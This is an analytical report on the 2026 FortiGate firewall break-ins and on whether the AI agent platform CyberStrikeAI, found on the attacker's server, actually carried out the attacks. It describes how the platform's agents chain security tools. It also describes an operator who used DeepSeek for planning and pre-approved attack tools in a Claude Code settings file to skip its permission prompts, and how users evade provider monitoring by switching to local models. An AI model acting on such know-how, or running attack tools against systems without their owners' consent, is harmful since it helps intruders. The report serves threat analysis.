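# CyberStrikeAI and the 2026 FortiGate firewall break-ins: Team Cymru's finding and the evidence for it

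## The firewall break-ins and the terms needed to follow the finding

Will Thomas of the threat-intelligence company Team Cymru reported in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that a server behind a wave of break-ins at FortiGate firewalls had also been running CyberStrikeAI, a free, open-source platform that lets an AI model select and run security-testing tools. Team Cymru's index of his articles dates the report to 2 March 2026. Amazon had described the break-ins about ten days earlier without mentioning the software. Press coverage of Thomas's finding followed within days of his report.

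The finding is about what was on a server, but some of the coverage turned it into a claim about how the attacker broke into the firewalls. The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026), for example, said the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". That larger claim needs its own evidence. Microsoft's analysts had the same gap in their evidence later in the year, when they traced an intrusion at an internet provider to a server with a CyberStrikeAI console on it. They wrote that the console tied the intruder to the software but "doesn't show how each action was performed", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

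### What Amazon reported

A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet and passes or blocks traffic according to rules an administrator sets. FortiGate is a line of firewalls from Fortinet. As ChannelNews' *L'IA permet à un pirate sans grande connaissance technique de compromettre* explains, the same device is often also the gateway for a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection through which staff outside the office reach internal systems. Administrators configure the device through its management interface, a login page or port. On many devices this interface is reachable from the open internet, although it does not have to be, and the break-ins depended on those devices.

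In AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, Amazon's threat-intelligence team counted over 600 compromised FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The team saw no exploitation of any FortiGate vulnerability. The 600 are devices, and the number of victims is probably smaller, since Amazon found clusters of firewalls that seemed to belong to one organisation or to a contractor running networks for several. The clusters lay in South Asia, Latin America, West Africa and Northern Europe, among other places, with no industry singled out. (These figures have nothing to do with those for FortiBleed, a far larger theft of FortiGate credentials. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, put that one at more than 86,000 devices.)

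The operator (whoever ran the campaign) scanned the internet for FortiGate management interfaces and tried commonly reused passwords on them. When a password worked and the device required no further verification, the operator copied its configuration file, which holds VPN users' passwords in recoverable form, administrators' credentials and a description of the network behind the firewall. The operator used this information to enter the internal network much as a remote employee would. In several organisations, the operator then took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's accounts and passwords, and looked for backup servers. Criminals who plan to encrypt a victim's files for ransom often target the backups first. Amazon interpreted the pattern as preparation for ransomware, though it described no ransomware being deployed.

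Amazon could tell all this in unusual detail because the operator had left attack plans, stolen configurations and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Language models had produced much of this material. The plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. The code had comments that only repeated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting the output than into making the programs robust. Amazon identified at least two commercial AI providers, which it did not name. The operator relied mainly on one service to write tools and plan attacks, and used the other for extra help with moving around inside a particular network. In one case the operator submitted the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach the machines that were still inaccessible.

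Amazon used these files to describe the operator as a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money, with low-to-medium technical skill and no known link to a state-sponsored group. The evidence is stronger for some of these conclusions than for others. Amazon identified the language from extensive notes in Russian, which do not establish the operator's nationality or location. It inferred the motive from indiscriminate targeting. The assessment of skill is well supported, since the operator's own notes record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports. When a ready-made attack failed, the operator could not debug it or build another, and moved on to an easier target.

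Amazon's most quoted conclusion is that AI gave this operator a reach that would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. This compares the campaign with a hypothetical one run without AI. Attackers were using automated tools to try common passwords on thousands of login pages long before language models could write code. The case for AI's contribution is stronger for what the operator did after getting in, because the amount and variety of custom code would normally suggest a team of developers.

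Amazon also published two server addresses, both with activity from 11 January to 18 February. It labelled one of them, 212.11.64.250, as infrastructure for scanning and exploitation. Thomas looked up this address. Amazon named the port scanner gogo and the vulnerability scanner Nuclei among the open-source programs in the operator's kit, but it did not name CyberStrikeAI. Its list of tools ends with "and others", so Amazon may never have come across the platform or may not have thought it worth singling out.

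### Testing tools, attack tools and agents

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems, with permission, and find the weaknesses before a criminal does. The testers need programs that scan networks, guess passwords and exploit flaws, and criminals need the same programs. The industry calls them offensive security tools, or OSTs. The standard example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for professional testers. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a survey of malicious infrastructure, found that it was still the dominant OST in 2025.

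Tools like CyberStrikeAI are dual-use, which here means that no technical feature separates legitimate use from harmful use. A scan is the same whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported that the tool came with a notice telling people to use it only on systems they owned or had explicit authorization to test. The notice could not prevent other uses. Amazon noted that professionals widely use the operator's other tools, so their presence on a network does not by itself indicate a compromise.

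By the same reasoning, we could infer very little about someone from finding CyberStrikeAI on a random server they rented. In the FortiGate case, though, Amazon had identified the server as an intruder's on other grounds before Thomas found the software there. So there is little doubt that the server's user was an intruder, but it is less clear what the software did.

Unlike older OSTs, CyberStrikeAI includes AI agents. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model gets a goal and a list of tools, and picks an action, such as scanning one address. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, carries out the scan and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and picks the next action, and the loop continues until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes the harness of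 a similar platform, ARTEX, which gives the model a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The model itself comes from elsewhere, and users can swap it for another.

A person can still direct an agent, as one did in Mandarin throughout the ARTEX campaign that iTnews covered. But when an attacker consults a chatbot, the model only writes a plan or a script, and a person has to run it and work out what went wrong, whereas an agent runs the commands and responds to errors itself. Most of what Amazon described in the FortiGate break-ins looks like consultation, with a model generating plans and code and a person getting stuck when conditions departed from the plan. CyberStrikeAI is built to work as an agent. If the attacker used it for much of the work in these break-ins, Amazon's account leaves out a large part of how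 they happened.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Without a standard, a programmer has to write a separate connection for every pairing of model and tool. With MCP, a small program in front of each tool lists what the tool can do and what inputs it needs, in a format that any compatible application can read. The model sends requests and receives results in that format. CyberStrikeAI's own description, quoted in the Russian security magazine Хакер (2026), advertises built-in support for MCP and AI agents. MCP is useful to the platform because it has more than 100 security tools to connect.

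### Team Cymru and its records

Thomas relied on two kinds of network record. The first is the service banner. A program that accepts network connections listens at a numbered port, and when something connects, it often returns a line or two of text identifying itself. Security companies continually scan the internet and store these replies. Thomas searched Team Cymru's stored scans for the address that Amazon had published and found a banner reading "CyberStrikeAI". A banner is decent evidence that a program was running and listening when the scan reached it, but it doesn't show what anyone did with the program.

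NetFlow, the other kind of data, started as a feature of Cisco's routers in the 1990s. A router groups passing packets into flows, each a run of packets from one address and port to another. It then exports a summary of each flow that gives the two addresses, the ports, the times and the volume, but not the content, much as an itemised phone bill lists who called whom and for how long but not what they said. In these records, Thomas found traffic between the operator's server and FortiGate devices. Хакер reported that analysis of NetFlow data had revealed the banner, but a banner is content, so it came from scanning instead. Neither source shows which program on the server sent the traffic.

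An ordinary company can collect flow records only from its own routers. Team Cymru has spent about 25 years persuading network operators to share theirs. Its marketing pages claim direct partnerships with more than 800 internet providers and, elsewhere, over 1,000 data-sharing partners and more than 400 billion observed connections a day. Even if these figures are accurate, the records cover only part of the internet's traffic, so a missing flow proves little, although a recorded one is good evidence of contact.

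Thomas, who publishes under the name BushidoToken, is a senior threat intelligence advisor at the company. According to mnemonic's *Will Thomas*, a guest biography for a podcast, he also teaches a course on cybercrime intelligence for the training organisation SANS and co-founded Curated Intelligence, a community of threat intelligence researchers. His GitHub profile shows that he has worked in threat intelligence since 2019, with earlier posts at Cyjax and Equinix. Besides network data, his article on CyberStrikeAI gives his assessment that the platform's developer, known on GitHub as Ed1s0nZ, has some ties to the Chinese government. He does not identify the developer as the operator.

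### The order of events

The exact day of Amazon's report is the least certain date in the sequence, but the report was out by 20 February, when Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) covered it. The last two entries below concern the platform's later history. In September, the security company ThreatBook announced its purchase of CyberStrikeAI, according to its *News Releases*. Two months later, it took the open-source version offline because attackers were using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described one such attacker, who used 44 of the platform's agents, mostly against organisations in Japan.

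| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2025 | Ed1s0nZ makes the first commit (a saved change to the code) in CyberStrikeAI's public repository |
| 11 January 2026 | Earliest activity that Amazon recorded in the break-ins |
| 20 January | Start of the period in which Team Cymru observed 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI |
| 30 January | Team Cymru's last sighting of CyberStrikeAI on the operator's server |
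| 18 February | Latest activity that Amazon recorded |
| By 20 February | Amazon publishes its report |
| 26 February | Team Cymru's observation period ends |
| 2 March | Team Cymru publishes Thomas's finding |
| 30 September | ThreatBook announces that it has acquired CyberStrikeAI |
| 26 November | ThreatBook discontinues the open-source version |

CyberStrikeAI had been public for about nine weeks when the break-ins began, so the operator was an early user. The entry for 30 January falls within the campaign, so the software was on the server during the break-ins, but Amazon recorded activity from the same address for another 19 days. The operator may have removed the platform by then or moved it to another port or machine, or the scans may have missed it. Team Cymru's list of addresses gives only a last-seen date for each server, so it does not show when the software was installed either.

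## What CyberStrikeAI does, according to its own documentation

The original CyberStrikeAI repository is no longer on GitHub, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, but users had copied it at different dates before ThreatBook withdrew it. The most useful copy for the FortiGate case is by the GitHub user StoyKK. Its changelog ends on 1 January 2026, ten days before the break-ins began. The project's June 2026 README (the page that introduces a repository to visitors) describes a much larger program. Both versions give the developer's account of what the software is for and how it works, but no measurements of how well it works.

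### One test, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to examine a practice machine, a web server with deliberate weaknesses that the tester's employer owns and keeps on an isolated lab network. The tester logs in to CyberStrikeAI's web console and asks in ordinary language for a scan of the machine and a check of its web application. One sentence is enough, and the sample requests in the documentation are no longer than that.

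The tester also picks a role from a menu. A role is a short text file that lists the tools the model may use and contains instructions, which the platform puts before the tester's request. Another copy of the repository, by the GitHub user Said-Slassi, includes a sample role for penetration testing. Its instructions are to act as a professional tester and look for common web vulnerabilities, and it allows six security tools plus functions for recording findings and searching stored notes. There are at least a dozen roles, including some for cloud audits and some for capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking competitions on purpose-built targets. StoyKK's copy has no roles, so the request went to the model without role instructions.

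The platform now sends the request, the instructions and a description of each permitted tool to an outside language model. The model returns the name of a tool and values for its settings. Here it would probably start with Nmap, which finds a machine's open ports and identifies the programs listening on them. The platform combines the model's values with a recipe, another short text file, to build a command, and then runs it. The recipe gives the program's name and usual options, and explains each setting in plain language to help the model fill it in.

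Models sometimes request tools incorrectly. The developer's release note from about 1 April 2026, preserved in NewReleases' *github Ed1s0nZ/CyberStrikeAI v1.4.7*, describes two fixes to the multi-agent version of the loop. Previously, a request for a nonexistent tool crashed the run. After the update, the model received an error message instead, and a badly formed request led to a limited number of retries with a hint.

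If the scan finds a web server on one port, the platform returns that result to the model, which might next choose Nuclei to check the server against a library of known weaknesses. Scanners can produce megabytes of output, far more than a model can usefully read. The January version therefore saved any output above 200 kilobytes to a separate file that the model could search or read a page at a time. By June, the platform summarized large outputs and kept the full text on disk.

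If Nuclei reports an outdated component, the model can look it up in a knowledge base of security notes, test a form on the site with another tool, and record each weakness with a severity rating. The loop ends when the model has nothing more to run and writes its answer, when it reaches a limit on rounds, or when the tester stops it. NewReleases' copy of the v1.5.0 note calls this single-agent design ReAct, the usual name for having a model alternate between reasoning and acting.

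The platform saves every conversation and tool run in a database, and the tester can replay them. A model uses this record to draw an attack-chain graph, which connects the lab machine, the tools, the weaknesses and the steps that led from one to the next. The graph is the model's interpretation and can be wrong. Until a fix in early April, some runs with several agents produced an empty graph even though tools had run, according to the v1.4.8 note on NewReleases. The database would therefore be a better source than the graph for an investigator who recovered a CyberStrikeAI server.

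### The tools and what the platform adds to them

The README advertises more than 100 tools and names 75 of them, in 15 categories. The January and June versions name the same tools.

| Category | What the tools do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network scanners | Find live machines and open ports | Nmap, Masscan |
| Web application scanners | Look for hidden pages and faulty inputs | sqlmap, Nikto |
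| Vulnerability scanners | Compare a target with known weaknesses | Nuclei, WPScan |
| Subdomain enumeration | List the web addresses under a domain | Amass, subfinder |
| Device search engines | Look up exposed devices in existing scan databases | FOFA, ZoomEye |
| API security | Test the interfaces through which programs exchange data | Arjun, graphql-scanner |
| Container security | Check packaged applications and the systems that run them | Trivy, kube-bench |
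| Cloud security | Audit the settings of cloud accounts | Prowler, Scout Suite |
| Binary analysis | Take compiled programs apart | Ghidra, radare2 |
| Exploitation | Use a weakness to gain control | Metasploit, pwntools |
| Password cracking | Recover passwords from their scrambled stored form | Hashcat, John the Ripper |
| Forensics | Examine memory and files for traces | Volatility, ExifTool |
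| Post-exploitation | Gain more privileges and map the network after entry | Mimikatz, BloodHound |
| Contest utilities | Solve capture-the-flag puzzles | CyberChef, zsteg |
| System helpers | Run commands and edit files | exec, create-file |

Almost all of these programs existed before CyberStrikeAI. Nmap dates from 1997 and Metasploit from 2003, and the US National Security Agency released Ghidra to the public in 2019. Several, such as Trivy and kube-bench, are mainly for administrators checking their own systems.

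The README's phrase "ships with" also overstates what the download contains, which is recipes for the tools. Users install most of the programs themselves, and when one is missing, the model tries a substitute. So finding CyberStrikeAI on a server does not show which of these tools were there with it. Amazon found Nuclei in the FortiGate operator's kit, and CyberStrikeAI has a recipe for Nuclei, but this does not show that the operator used CyberStrikeAI, because they could just as well have run Nuclei by hand. Gogo, the port scanner that Amazon named, is not among the 75 tools.

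The platform automates the work a person used to do between running one tool and the next. Security teams have long written scripts that run scanners in a fixed order. An agent can also drop an attack that isn't working or follow up an unexpected result, though how well it does this depends on the model.

At first, the model could use earlier results only within the same conversation. The knowledge base, which the developer added on 20 December 2025, holds general security notes and contains nothing about a particular target unless the user adds it. The platform began to carry facts about a target from one conversation to the next automatically in late May 2026, according to NewReleases' copy of the v1.6.23 note. From early 2026 the model could also use "skills", folders of written guidance on particular kinds of test. skills.sh's *ed1s0nz/cyberstrikeai* lists 22 of them. Most cover ways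 of attacking web applications, but others deal with incident response, secure code review and security training for staff.

The console lets users follow running tools, keep a list of weaknesses and queue tasks in one place. The queue was added on 1 January 2026, shortly before the break-ins, and would suit someone with a long list of targets. But it runs tasks one at a time, each as a separate conversation with a model, so an ordinary script would be much faster and cheaper for trying common passwords on thousands of login pages.

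Other projects also offered this combination. Trendshift's *AIPentest/CyberStrikeAI* (2026), a page that tracks the repository, lists similar projects. One of them, HexStrike AI, is advertised as letting models run more than 150 security tools through MCP.

### The dependence on an outside model

CyberStrikeAI has no language model of its own, so the user has to supply credentials for one before first use. The documentation names GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, but any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format will work.

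This means that changes outside the developer's control can break parts of the platform. In June 2026 the developer had to repair one of the multi-agent modes because DeepSeek's V4 models reasoned at length by default. That setting conflicted with the platform's requirement that the model call a particular tool, so DeepSeek's service rejected the requests, according to NewReleases' copy of the v1.6.32 note.

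The platform's dependence on a model also gives the company running that model a chance to notice misuse. In every round, the platform sends the company the user's request and the results from earlier tools. The makers of Nmap get no such information about how people use it. A model provider can look for suspicious patterns across a whole conversation, close an account, and train its model to refuse certain requests.

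Requests for scans and attacks can serve either legitimate testing or crime, and the provider usually can't tell who owns the target or whether the owner agreed. The sample role presents the model as a professional tester without mentioning permission, and a criminal could easily add a false claim of it. A provider that refused all such requests would lose its legitimate security customers, but accepting every claim of authorization would stop hardly anyone. Patterns such as hundreds of unrelated targets in many countries are better evidence of misuse than any single request, though a user can hide them by spreading the work over several accounts.

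If one provider turns a user away, the user can also enter another provider's details in the settings. CyberStrikeAI can also work with one of the many downloadable models on the user's own hardware, because common programs for running them accept requests in OpenAI's format. No provider then sees what the user sends. Legitimate testers have a reason to do this too, since the results sent to a commercial service include their clients' weaknesses.

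In the FortiGate case, the operator relied on at least two commercial services. The companies that run them may hold records of the operator's requests, perhaps including any that came through CyberStrikeAI. Amazon does not link either service to CyberStrikeAI in its account.

### Whom the safeguards protect

The documentation's "Built-in Safeguards" section, which is the same in January and June, lists a check for missing model credentials, automatically generated passwords, authentication for requests to the console, and time limits and isolation for each tool, with logs for diagnosing faults. All of these protect the person running the software or that person's computer, and none concerns the target.

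The developer added a password login on 13 November 2025, five days after the first commit, to keep strangers out of the console. This also slightly benefits other people, because a stranger who found an open console could launch attacks from it. By default the console accepted connections from anywhere on port 8080, which helps explain why internet scanners could see it. Other programs can use the tools through a separate MCP interface, which in the June version required no authentication unless the user had set it up.

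Audit logs are more useful to both sides of an authorized test. If a client's server fails during the test, the log can help show whether the tester caused the failure and whether the tester stayed within the agreed limits. But the log is on the user's own machine, so it helps the victims of a break-in only if an investigator gets to it before the intruder deletes it. A surviving log from the FortiGate operator's server could probably show how much of the campaign was run through CyberStrikeAI, but neither Amazon nor Team Cymru has reported finding one.

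CyberStrikeAI began restricting tools when it added roles, at some point between 1 January and 2 March 2026. The restrictions keep a model on task and can stop it from running a disruptive program on a fragile system. But the user chooses the role and can rewrite it, and a role that includes the helper for running commands restricts very little. Roles also don't limit which targets the model may use its tools on, and the sample recipe for Nmap accepts any internet address or domain name.

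The developer added human approval to CyberStrikeAI in late April, about two months after the last activity that Amazon recorded in the break-ins. NewReleases' copy of the v1.5.5 note presents it as a new feature that lets users make the model wait for permission before it runs a tool, and list tools that never need permission. The v1.6.4 note on NewReleases, from early May, describes a new way to stop a single running tool and tell the model why. These controls are useful protection against a model's mistakes, such as an attack that would crash a client's working system. They don't protect a criminal's target, because the criminal would be the one giving approval.

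The disclaimer, which limits use to authorized tests, is the only safeguard that mentions the target's owner. In the June README, it requires written authorization and makes users responsible for any misuse. StoyKK's copy from early January has neither a disclaimer nor a software licence, so "open-source" was a loose description of the project at the time. Said-Slassi's undated copy has both, but lacks a feature that the platform had by late March. The disclaimer was therefore probably added between early January and late March, and the FortiGate operator may have installed the software without seeing it. Seeing it is very unlikely to have deterred someone breaking into hundreds of firewalls. The notice mainly protects the developer, though it may also remind an honest but careless user to get permission.

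None of the three copies describes a check that the target's owner has consented. Some commercial web scanners require customers to prove that they control a site, for example by placing a file on it, before a scan can start. Because CyberStrikeAI is open source, users could ignore or remove any restriction in it, including a check like this. Nmap and Metasploit don't have one either, so its absence from CyberStrikeAI is weak evidence about the developer's intentions.

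ThreatBook offers the closed edition only to businesses it has verified and reserves the right to withdraw access after misuse, Infosecurity Magazine reported. These controls do not establish that a customer has permission for each target.

### The version available during the break-ins

Many of the platform's most striking features were added after the break-ins. In the table below, dates up to 1 January come from the changelog in StoyKK's copy, and later dates come mostly from release notes. The table uses "by" where a release note describes an improvement to an existing feature.

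| Date | Feature |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Password login |
| 15–20 November | Connections to outside MCP servers, attack-chain graph, automatic condensing of large outputs |
| 7 and 19 December | FOFA and ZoomEye searches |
| 20 December | Knowledge base |
| 25 December | Records of discovered vulnerabilities |
| 1 January 2026 | Queue for batches of tasks |
| By 2 March | Roles and skills |
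| By late March | Management of web shells, first multi-agent mode |
| Mid-April | Two further multi-agent modes |
| Late April | Human approval |
| By early May | Built-in C2 framework |
| Late May | Shared memory across conversations |
| By mid-July | Different permissions for different users |

CyberStrikeAI added roles and skills around the time of the campaign, so the operator may or may not have had them. Team Cymru last saw the platform on the operator's server on 30 January. Both features existed by the time Team Cymru quoted a description of the software that mentions them. SourceForge (2026) also mentions them in a listing registered on 4 February, but someone may have written or updated the text later.

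A web shell is a small script that an intruder or security tester plants on a web server to run commands there. In late March, the v1.4.2 note on NewReleases already described improvements to CyberStrikeAI's web-shell manager. By June, the manager let users browse and change files on the compromised server, or leave the work to an AI assistant that retained earlier conversations about that server.

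The C2 framework does a similar job for other kinds of computer. It creates a small program to run on the compromised machine, waits for it to connect over an encrypted channel, and sends it tasks. The AI agent can do all this itself. In early May the developer let users turn C2 off in the console, partly to meet compliance requirements, according to NewReleases' copy of the v1.6.1 release note. Professional testers use both kinds of software to show clients how far an intruder could get. But both are useful only after a system has been compromised, so adding them took the platform well beyond finding weaknesses.

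In the first multi-agent mode, a coordinator hands tasks to specialised agents. The modes added in April use either a planner that revises its plan as results come in or a supervisor that passes control from one agent to another. So the attacker who later used 44 of the platform's agents, mostly against Japanese organisations, probably had a considerably more capable program than the FortiGate operator.

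The project's description of itself changed too. In January and June it was an "AI-native security testing platform". In July, DEV.co's profile described it as automating "authorized security operations" through "governed, auditable actions" and human oversight. Trendshift's page from November uses similar language about "governed execution". The new wording partly reflects real additions. By then, users could require approval for tools and an organisation could limit what its staff did, according to NewReleases' copy of the v1.7.3 note. The wording may also reflect the bad publicity since March or an effort to attract corporate customers. It doesn't describe the January software, which had neither control.

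The January version of CyberStrikeAI had recipes for scanning networks, exploiting known flaws and moving through a Windows network after entry. It had no command-and-control (C2) framework of its own, although Metasploit, one of its listed tools, can control compromised machines. The operator got in by trying common passwords on live login pages, and none of the 75 named tools is a dedicated program for that. The password crackers on the list work on stored password data that the user already has. CyberStrikeAI could still have been used for this step, because some of the unnamed tools may do the job, and the helper for running commands lets the model use other programs. But the documentation gives no reason to think the platform was especially suited to it, and the whole campaign depended on this step.

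## What connects CyberStrikeAI to the break-ins: network records and recovered files

Evidence of what CyberStrikeAI did for the FortiGate operator has to come from the operator's server, because the software's documentation shows only what it could have done. External scans found CyberStrikeAI on the server. Many of the operator's files were also publicly accessible there, and the published accounts of those files name other software for almost every step of the break-ins.

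### The banner and the traffic

Thomas found the CyberStrikeAI banner in Team Cymru's scans of 212.11.64.250. Хакер reported that it was on port 8080, the software's default. Thomas then found traffic between this address and FortiGate devices, which he captioned "IP address running CyberStrikeAI targeting a Fortinet FortiGate device". The address ran CyberStrikeAI and contacted firewalls, but a reader could easily take the caption to mean that CyberStrikeAI did the targeting.

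The banner is probably genuine. Anyone can make a program return a false one, and researchers sometimes do this to set up decoys, but CyberStrikeAI was barely known in January 2026 and an intruder had nothing obvious to gain by pretending to run it. Many web programs use port 8080, so the port number alone would mean little, but together with the name it suggests an installation left on its default settings.

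The banner is almost no evidence of whether or how anyone used the console. A console that has run hundreds of tasks would look the same to a scanner as one that its owner installed and forgot, and the scanner couldn't detect whether anyone had connected a language model.

Another weakness is that the flow records don't show which program on a server connected to a firewall. They show which port on the firewall received the connection, but the server's operating system normally assigns a temporary port number at its own end, and that number doesn't identify the program. A login attempt by a homemade script would look much the same as one by CyberStrikeAI. The volume of data can hint at what happened, since a large transfer from the firewall to the server might be a copied configuration file, but it doesn't identify the program either.

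So the traffic mainly confirms Amazon's earlier report that this address attacked FortiGate devices. The same traffic would have been there whether or not CyberStrikeAI was installed.

According to Black & White Path's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances*, the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io classified this server as an active command-and-control and relay node. A relay passes on traffic for other machines, so some of the server's traffic may have come from programs running elsewhere.

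Traffic in the other direction, into port 8080, would be more useful because it would show when people opened the console, roughly how much data they exchanged with it, and from which addresses. Long daily sessions during the break-ins would be decent evidence of real use. A complete lack of connections would suggest an idle installation, although a user could reach the console through an encrypted tunnel on another port, and Team Cymru sees only part of the internet's traffic. Thomas's article doesn't discuss such connections.

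### The last sighting and the second address

Team Cymru last saw the software on this address on 30 January, exactly halfway through the activity that Amazon recorded there. If CyberStrikeAI had been carrying out most of that activity, we would expect it to be there in the second half as well.

The 19-day gap is uncertain, however. AWS lists the same first and last dates for both addresses it published, and those are also the dates of the whole campaign. Amazon may have given each address the campaign's dates, in which case we don't know when this server stopped being active. But Black & White Path reported that analysts found the server offering the operator's files in early February, so it was still online for at least a short time after the last sighting.

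Team Cymru's scans kept finding CyberStrikeAI at other addresses until 26 February, so an end to scanning doesn't explain why the software disappeared from the records for this address. Brief appearances were also common, with eight of the 21 addresses, including this one, gone from the records by 2 February. If the operator kept using the software on the same machine, the scans must have missed it, perhaps because it no longer accepted outside connections.

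Amazon's other address isn't on Team Cymru's list. Amazon said only that the operator used it for "threat operations". CyberStrikeAI normally runs its tools on the machine where it is installed, so the operator probably used other software to launch anything from this second server. The address's absence from the list is weak evidence, though, because a CyberStrikeAI console that accepts no outside connections wouldn't show up in a scan.

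### The files on the same server

On 21 February 2026, a day after the first press coverage of Amazon's report, the independent security blog Cyber and Ramen published *LLMs in the Kill Chain*. The post describes a server that exposed the working files of what appears to be the same operation. Codex Consulting Group's *AI-Assisted Hacker Breaches 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Across 55 Countries* (2026) counts 1,402 files in 139 subdirectories. They included maps of companies' user accounts and password data, as well as the kinds of plans, configurations and code that Amazon had described. The security company Aviatrix cites both the post and Amazon's report as sources on the campaign.

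Amazon gave two addresses but didn't say which one held the files it saw. Black & White Path places them on port 9999 of 212.11.64.250. The CyberStrikeAI banner was at the same address, so the files are the best available evidence of what the operator was running there.

The recovered files are only part of what was on the machine. Black & White Path identifies the program that exposed them as a SimpleHTTP server, a basic file-sharing program of the kind that comes with the Python language. Such a program normally shares one folder and everything inside it, so CyberStrikeAI could have been in another folder that visitors couldn't see.

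Several outlets summarized the blog post, most fully CyberInsider in *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*. Together, the summaries from CyberInsider, Codex Consulting Group, Black & White Path and Cyber Security News (*Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide*) name about a dozen programs, but none mentions CyberStrikeAI. All four retell the same post, so this counts as a single omission. A short article about 1,402 files will also leave out a lot.

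Thomas's article is another hint that the files contained no obvious trace of the platform. It appeared nine days after the blog post and relies on scan data as evidence that CyberStrikeAI was present. A CyberStrikeAI log from the operator's own folders would have made his case much stronger, so he had good reason to cite one if he knew of it. A complete list of the file names would test this better than either omission does.

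### ARXON and CHECKER2

The files that drew the most interest were two programs that the operator had apparently built with AI help. One of them, ARXON, was a custom MCP server written in Python. Besides connecting models to tools, it collected information about each victim and managed how the models used it.

ARXON started with a stolen firewall configuration and worked out the layout of the network behind the firewall. It sent this layout to DeepSeek, which returned an attack plan that ranked the routes to powerful administrator accounts and valuable systems. Claude received the resulting tasks and wrote scripts or ran tools. ARXON added the findings to a store of knowledge about that target, so each request could build on the last. Codex Consulting Group also reports that the operator used scripts from this process to change settings on victims' systems.

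CHECKER2, written in Go, ran many jobs at once, each in a container (an isolated package holding a program and whatever it needs to run). Each job took one firewall's configuration, tried to connect to the VPN, mapped the network on the other side and passed the results to ARXON.

Assured (2026) attributes several more steps to CHECKER2, including sorting networks by size and running gogo and Nuclei. Amazon described the same steps for a custom reconnaissance tool that it did not name. The two could well be the same program, since Amazon reported that one version of the tool was written in Go, but Assured may instead have merged two separate descriptions.

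A log of CHECKER2's work from one deployment lists 2,516 targets in 106 countries, far more than the 600 or so devices that Amazon counted. It is the largest record of automated activity in the published accounts. Codex Consulting Group and Assured both call these potential targets, and being listed doesn't mean that the operator broke into a device. The number is still hard to explain, because if every job began with a stolen configuration, as CyberInsider reports, somebody had already copied the configurations of over 2,500 firewalls. The operator may have obtained some of them from other people, or Amazon may have seen only part of the campaign.

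CyberInsider describes the intrusion at one victim, an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The operator used an administrator account with read-only access to copy the firewall's full configuration. Two Python scripts then probably decrypted the passwords in it, some of which also worked on the company's internal network. The operator entered through the VPN, examined the network and gave the results to ARXON, which used the commercial models to produce plans and reports during the intrusion. The account does not mention CyberStrikeAI.

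### The models, and the agent that ran the tools

Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*, credits Cyber and Ramen and another research group, Ctrl-Alt-Int3l, with identifying Claude and DeepSeek as the AI services that Amazon had left unnamed. The accounts agree that the operator used Claude to assess vulnerabilities and run attack tools, but they differ on DeepSeek's role. Cimpanu says it wrote scripts for reconnaissance and for extracting configurations, while Codex Consulting Group and others say it planned attacks.

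The evidence of Claude's use includes folders named "claude" and "claude-0", which held saved prompts and task results, and a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code normally asks for permission before running a potentially risky command. The operator's settings approved several attack tools in advance, with a victim's credentials already filled in.

Amazon's report had mostly described the operator consulting AI, but the operator had also set up an AI agent that could run attack tools without asking for approval. The settings file shows only that the agent had permission to use these tools. The saved results suggest that it did at least some work, but they don't show how much of the campaign it carried out.

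The operator's use of both models is weak evidence of a connection to CyberStrikeAI, which also has agents and supports both. Many people use both models, and the files show that this operator reached them through ARXON and Claude Code.

The table below sets out which software the published accounts connect with each part of the operation.

| Part of the operation | Software | Source |
|---|---|---|
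| Scanning the internet for login pages | Custom scripts | AWS |
| Trying passwords | The operator's tooling, not named | AWS |
| Decoding stolen configurations | Custom Python scripts | AWS |
| Connecting to many VPNs at once | CHECKER2 | CyberInsider |
| Mapping internal networks | A custom tool with gogo and Nuclei | AWS |
| Planning attacks | ARXON with DeepSeek | Black & White Path |
| Running attack tools with less supervision | Claude Code | Codex Consulting Group |
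| Extracting passwords from backup servers | PowerShell scripts and decryption programs | AWS |

The main gap in the evidence is the password-guessing step, for which CyberStrikeAI was poorly suited. The operator had already generated scripts to scan in bulk and automate VPN connections, and a script that tries common passwords is no harder to write.

### The earlier use of HexStrike AI

Black & White Path reports that the same host was exposing similar folders in December 2025. Logs from that month show the operator using HexStrike AI, a similar platform that Trendshift lists alongside CyberStrikeAI. By February the operator had replaced it with ARXON and CHECKER2. Assured says the change happened within eight weeks, and Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* also describes a move from public frameworks to custom tools between December and February.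 According to Cimpanu, Cyber and Ramen dates the campaign's start to December, when the operator was still experimenting.

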